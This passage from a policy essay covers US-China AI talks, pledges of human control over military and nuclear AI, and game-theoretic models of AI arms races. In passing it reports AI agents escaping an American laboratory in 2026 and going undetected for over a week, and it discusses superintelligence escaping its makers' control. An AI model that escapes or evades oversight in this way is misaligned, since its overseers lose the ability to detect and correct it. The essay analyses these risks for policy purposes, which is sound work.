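The guardrails came out of talks that began in September. China's commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI that month, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September, they agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

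It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials, so the deadline was met only if the summit counts.

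The warning channel could be useful against shared harm. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officers might take this for an attack, and a quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The sender would also have to know that its agents had escaped, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to discover this. The channel also does not redesign or restrict any weapon.

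Bessent described a much stronger agreement after the Shenzhen summit. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, this would broadly restrict the use of AI and would be hard to reconcile with the "completely autonomous systems" in the April targeting doctrine, unless the armed forces used them only for minor actions.

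The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's words beside a report from Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi's reported statement could apply equally to civilian AI such as chatbots. The restriction rests on an American official's description of a conversation until the governments publish a common text or their armed forces issue orders to carry it out.

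### How China writes about control

Chinese diplomats have endorsed human control for years, but in terms that would barely restrict the People's Liberation Army. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, they listed five features of an unacceptable weapon. It would be lethal, act without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from its surroundings in ways beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five, one that could be switched off would fall outside the definition. Few commanders would want a weapon they could never stop, so a ban on such weapons would hardly affect what armies plan to do.

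China set a more demanding standard in a 2021 paper on military AI, arguing that people must keep control of weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that ignored its recall signal would not meet that standard. However, China was describing what all countries should do, and the paper does not show what the PLA requires of its own equipment.

Military journals are more revealing. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by officers and defence experts. Many of the writers expected AI to be central to future wars, but they doubted that current systems were trustworthy enough for battle and worried about poor data and hostile interference. They mostly treated these problems as reasons to improve AI rather than to use less of it. Such articles are contributions to a debate, and an officer may write about a problem partly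 to win money for solving it.

The PLA also has a political reason to care about control. It is the armed force of the Communist Party, whose leaders insist that it obey them. They would presumably dislike a weapon that chose its own targets for the same reason they would dislike an independent-minded general. But leaders who distrust their junior officers might also prefer software that carries out orders without question. Outsiders cannot easily judge which consideration matters more, because the PLA does not publish an equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

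The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced rules. More than 120 countries met there in November 2026, and nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly. Every country had to agree, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the conference gave itself two more years to develop proposals, which need not be binding. Meanwhile, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to the target.

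### Decisions to launch nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest commitment on human control that the United States and China have both announced. Each government published the point in its summary of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Inspection would be difficult because software, like the target coordinates that worried Carl Sagan, is easy to change after inspectors leave.

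The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. A month after the Lima meeting, the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 set a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's orders to use nuclear weapons.

These commitments restrict use, but they forbid something that hardly anyone in government had publicly asked for. A leader has little reason to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without him. By renouncing one, he would give up some deterrence only if he feared that an enemy could kill everyone with authority to retaliate, the problem Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine was supposed to solve. Most governments therefore give up little by making this promise, but it is still worth having because it gives officials grounds to refuse if someone proposes automatic retaliation in a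 crisis.

The Lima wording also covers only the final decision. AI could still sort the radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and draw up the president's options, the uses that worry Kimball. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that AI was displacing human judgment in military affairs, "including in the nuclear domain", as dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* paraphrased him. The following month Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met as a group for the first time and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

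## Would stronger evidence lower the military value placed on AI?

Armed forces have mostly kept adopting AI despite the warnings of 2026. Those warnings came largely from civilian companies and laboratory tests, so an officer could reasonably doubt that they applied to his own equipment. If much stronger evidence showed that a particular kind of military AI was likely to seriously harm the side using it, officials would probably value it less unless they could repair the fault or feared a rival who kept the weapon. Often at least one of those exceptions would apply.

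### Reasons to expect a fall in value

Richard Danzig, once President Clinton's navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Armed forces want better technology than their enemies partly because it deters attack, but Danzig argued that deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to countries with lower safety standards, whose accidents can cross borders. He expected the American security establishment to lose control of what it created a number of times, and thought that keeping people "in the loop" offered little protection and would offer less over time.

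If Danzig is right, planners overstate a new weapon's value when they count its deterrent effect but ignore the risk of accidents. Good evidence about accidents would let them account for that risk, but Danzig also thought nobody could estimate it reliably. He wanted the armed forces to design systems that fail less badly, plan for accidents, and work with opponents on shared controls and ways of reporting trouble, but he didn't recommend giving up the technology.

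In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a stronger argument about a more extreme technology, artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that would vastly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of a race to build ASI say it would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask what would follow from it.

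A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the advantage would probably be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast. Otherwise rivals would have time to catch up, steal the research or attack the project. Fast improvement would leave engineers little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stopped working. A government that believes ASI would be decisive therefore also has more reason to think it dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race could also help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

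This is a good answer to anyone who expects total victory from ASI and treats controlling it as a minor problem, but it is much less persuasive to an official who expects only a modest advantage from AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that in 2024 most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, not a race to ASI. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is.

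In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of an ASI if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers a Chinese ASI equally bad whether or not China controls it. Building is then the less dangerous choice, although it risks everyone's survival. New evidence would reverse the decision only if it raised the estimated chance of losing control above 20 percent or lowered the estimated chance of China building an ASI below 10 percent.

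### Reasons to expect little change

Most military AI is far less capable than superintelligence. Software that predicts when a helicopter needs a new gearbox is useful to a single squadron, and if it fails, the squadron can go back to its old maintenance schedule. AI also has civilian uses. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) lists better health care and higher productivity among its possible benefits, and productivity gains compound over time. A government would therefore have reason to keep developing AI even if its military lost interest.

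Better evidence also tends to help engineers. If researchers can reproduce an accident by introducing its suspected cause, and prevent it by removing that cause, the manufacturer learns what to fix. The same study might lower the military value of the current version and raise that of the next. Armies responded in roughly this way to the faults of gas and cluster munitions.

Danzig's later views show that someone can take accidents seriously without being cautious about adoption. In ChinaTalk's interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he discussed his paper subtitled "The Fierce Urgency of Now" and said that the Defense Department did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed". He may still have expected the accidents he predicted in 2018. A person can believe that a technology will go wrong and that falling behind in it would be worse. Hegseth told his officials something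 close to this in January 2026.

### Two states and one dangerous weapon

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each decide whether to deploy a new AI weapon. Having it alone is worth +30, and facing it alone is worth −30. If both have it or neither does, the value is 0. Each deployment fails with probability q, independently of the other. One failure subtracts 100, and a second subtracts nothing more.

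Suppose first that the harm is private, meaning a failure hurts only the state whose weapon failed. Deploying improves a state's position by 30 whatever its rival does, either from 0 to +30 or from −30 to 0, but it also brings an expected loss of 100q. Each state therefore deploys if q is below 0.3 and abstains if q is above 0.3. Evidence that raised a state's estimate of q from 0.2 to 0.4 would make it give up the weapon even if its rival kept its own, unless its engineers could bring q back down.

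If the harm is shared, a failure by either state makes each state lose 100. The table gives the expected result for one state.

| Who deploys | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0 | 0 |
| This state only | +20 | −10 |
| Its rival only | −40 | −70 |
| Both states | −19 | −64 |

At q = 0.1, each state does better by deploying whatever its rival does, so both deploy and end up at −19, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by abstaining together. At q = 0.4, a state would lose 10 by deploying if its rival abstained, so mutual restraint is stable once both states reach it. But if the rival deploys, the state still does better by deploying too, getting −64 instead of −70.

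Raising the probability of failure further would not change a state's choice to deploy once its rival has deployed. At that point, the state's own weapon adds to the danger only if it fails and the rival's does not. The chance of this, q(1 − q), is never more than a quarter, so deploying adds an expected loss of at most 25 and avoids a disadvantage of 30. An official could accept all the evidence of danger and still recommend the weapon, much as nuclear winter gives a country little extra reason not to retaliate once the enemy's attack has started the fires that cause it.

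Stronger evidence would still make an agreement easier to keep, though it would not justify unilateral restraint. At q = 0.4, a state does better to hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 62.5 percent likely to deploy. At q = 0.5, that threshold rises to 80 percent. As the danger grows, each state can tolerate more doubt about the other, so inspections can be less thorough.

Doubts about the weapon's usefulness could do more than warnings about loss of control to discourage deployment. If the advantage were worth only 20, a state would abstain even when its rival deployed, provided q was between about 0.28 and 0.72. A trial showing that the weapon won fewer battles than its makers promised might persuade a general who was unmoved by warnings about loss of control.

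### What the published models add

Katzke and Futerman call the race to ASI a "trust dilemma", which is what the two-state example becomes at q = 0.4. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. Read in the usual way, their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, but their explanation makes the intended order clear. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is very low because they assume mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as mutual racing.

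In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad an uncontrolled artificial superintelligence would have to be before a state paused its development. They assume that a winner that raced would have a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone, while a winner that paused to work on safety would have no chance of causing one. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win. By their formulas, when two equally capable states compete and the winner gains everything, a state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if the catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival races, the catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad.

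In their model, a state can choose to abstain alone, but it must fear failure far more to do so than to abstain with others. In the two-state example, a state would likewise abstain alone at q = 0.4 if the loss from a failure exceeded 125. Evidence about the severity of a failure can therefore change a decision that evidence about its probability would not.

Uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI also makes a pause more attractive. Doubling that uncertainty in the formulas lowers the two figures from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the American strategy of January 2026 suggests the opposite. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns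 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and it then avoids disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, for a team that does not mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

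If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (en)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

These teams know exactly how much danger they add by cutting corners, and still do it. Even perfect evidence of the danger does not stop a race if losing seems about as bad as a disaster. In this model, a government that wanted its rival to be more careful would achieve more by becoming less threatening than by publishing more accident reports.

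Some knowledge also appears harmful in the model. If each of the two teams learns its own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because weak teams then take risks to compensate. But this is knowledge about progress, and none of these results means that governments should remain ignorant of how AI systems fail.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes races in which luck can also affect who wins. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small lead brings victory. On its scale, a lead of a tenth of a point gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 99 percent when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by skimping on safety.

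States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they discover that one is far ahead, but take greater risks if they discover that they are almost level. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. As an example of the harm secrecy can do, they cite Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production in the 1950s. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers offer one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with secrecy or openness, so the cases illustrate the theory but do not test it.

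This version of the model also covers races in which the loser tests the technology too. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its precautions partly benefit its rival and the state is still exposed to its rival's carelessness. The same weakness of shared harm would apply to two armies that both tested AI cyber weapons on internet-connected networks.

Making the technology safer does not always make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that choose each turn whether to wait, use a weaker but well-understood version of a technology, or use the most powerful version they can build. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by less than that.

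In one of the draft's cases, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states use the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20 percent, both can. If engineers reduce the danger from 21 to 16 percent, each use is safer, but both states start using a version they had been avoiding. Under the draft's other assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from roughly 4 to 17 percent.

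The same thing happens in the two-state example if engineers cut q from 0.4 to 0.1. Two states that had held back will both deploy, and the chance of a shared failure rises from zero to 19 percent. A partial repair can therefore be worse than none when the harm is shared. Further improvements eventually help, and a q of 0.01 leaves only about a 2 percent chance of failure. Stafford and colleagues find that safety research starts to help earlier when enmity is high, because hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

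These results suggest that states should agree on limits before a weapon becomes just safe enough to tempt them, but they don't justify neglecting safety. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that might help, in which the leading state shares other technical discoveries and the state that is behind agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The bargain doesn't need an outside authority to enforce it, but it works only in some circumstances.

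### How AI differs from nuclear winter

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the comparison in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They thought AI was more like nuclear winter, an uncertain disruption that spreads from one system to another, than like the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. Their examples were disinformation, political polarisation and faked media, which they said were already doing damage.

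The comparison is useful because it draws attention to harm that builds up through connected systems. But Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack wrote about society, not about weapons that harm their users. Such gradual harm would probably do little to lower AI's military value, because commanders would not see their own units suffer from it.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend nuclear analogies more generally in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They recognize that AI is different, but nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could check. That record is a good reason to study how negotiators worked, but it does not show that officials will react to an AI danger as they did to nuclear winter, and several differences could change their response.

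Nuclear winter would come from using weapons in a war. A country can keep thousands of warheads for decades without causing it, so the theory left their value for deterrence largely intact. AI can do harm while its makers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An armed force cannot avoid that danger by deciding never to use the system in battle, so the danger should lower the system's military value more than the theory of nuclear winter lowered the value of warheads.

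Nuclear weapons once posed a similar problem. Other physicists in the Manhattan Project shared Teller's fear that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, later said it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. His colleagues' calculations indicated that this was very unlikely, and they went ahead. Many of them had joined the project because they feared a rival. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into such a bomb, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" for it if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

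AI failures are easier to test for than nuclear winter, so officers can more easily believe in them and engineers can more easily correct them. Showing that a system is safe is harder. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the inspections under the INF Treaty, where inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from a permitted Soviet missile that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will behave well in a war. A test that finds no fault may have left out the situation that would reveal one, but a commander who wants the weapon can always cite the tests it has passed.

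Soviet and American scientists could discuss the same equations for nuclear winter, and for a time they used related computer models. The exchange has never been perfectly open. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a post on an online forum, outsiders cannot easily get the data and code behind the Los Alamos simulations. But rivals have more reason to distrust each other's evidence about AI, because the developer holds most of the records. A Chinese general who read an American report on rogue agents might suspect it was meant to slow China down.

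In the two-state example, shared danger produces restraint only if both states believe in it. Suppose one state has seen the evidence and puts q at 0.4, while the other does not believe it and puts q at 0.1. The sceptic will deploy whatever the other does, and the state that believes the evidence will then deploy too.

They would also find it hard to watch each other. After the first Soviet nuclear test, British and American aircraft collected radioactive debris on paper filters. According to an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, nothing similar would reveal the first superintelligence, and even its makers might take time to recognise it. Barrett's experiments suggest that people cooperate much less when they do not know the threshold for catastrophe.

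Small uses of AI are often safe as well as useful. A few nuclear explosions would probably not disturb the climate much either, but in 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked experts whether a nuclear war could be relied on to stay that small. The risk of nuclear winter applied to the very large attacks for which the superpowers had built most of their weapons. By contrast, AI could become too dangerous to command a fleet and still keep most of its value in repair shops, intelligence offices and short-range drones. But small uses of AI may not stay small, because an armed force might adopt it in many steps that each look reasonable, and software can spread much faster than warheads.

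Nine governments own all the world's nuclear weapons, roughly 12,000 of them according to Physics Today. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and some publish their models for anyone to copy. If a defence ministry stops trusting a model, the company can keep improving it for banks and hospitals, and a rival's army may be able to download it. A company may also withhold a model because of alarming results in its own tests, even if officers still want it.

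Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all military AI is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones. They are more hopeful about controlling ASI, because building it would probably take enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy depends on it yet. They would deal with autonomous drones in separate agreements. Controlling ASI would become harder if developers learned to spread its training over many small sites or to train it with far fewer chips.
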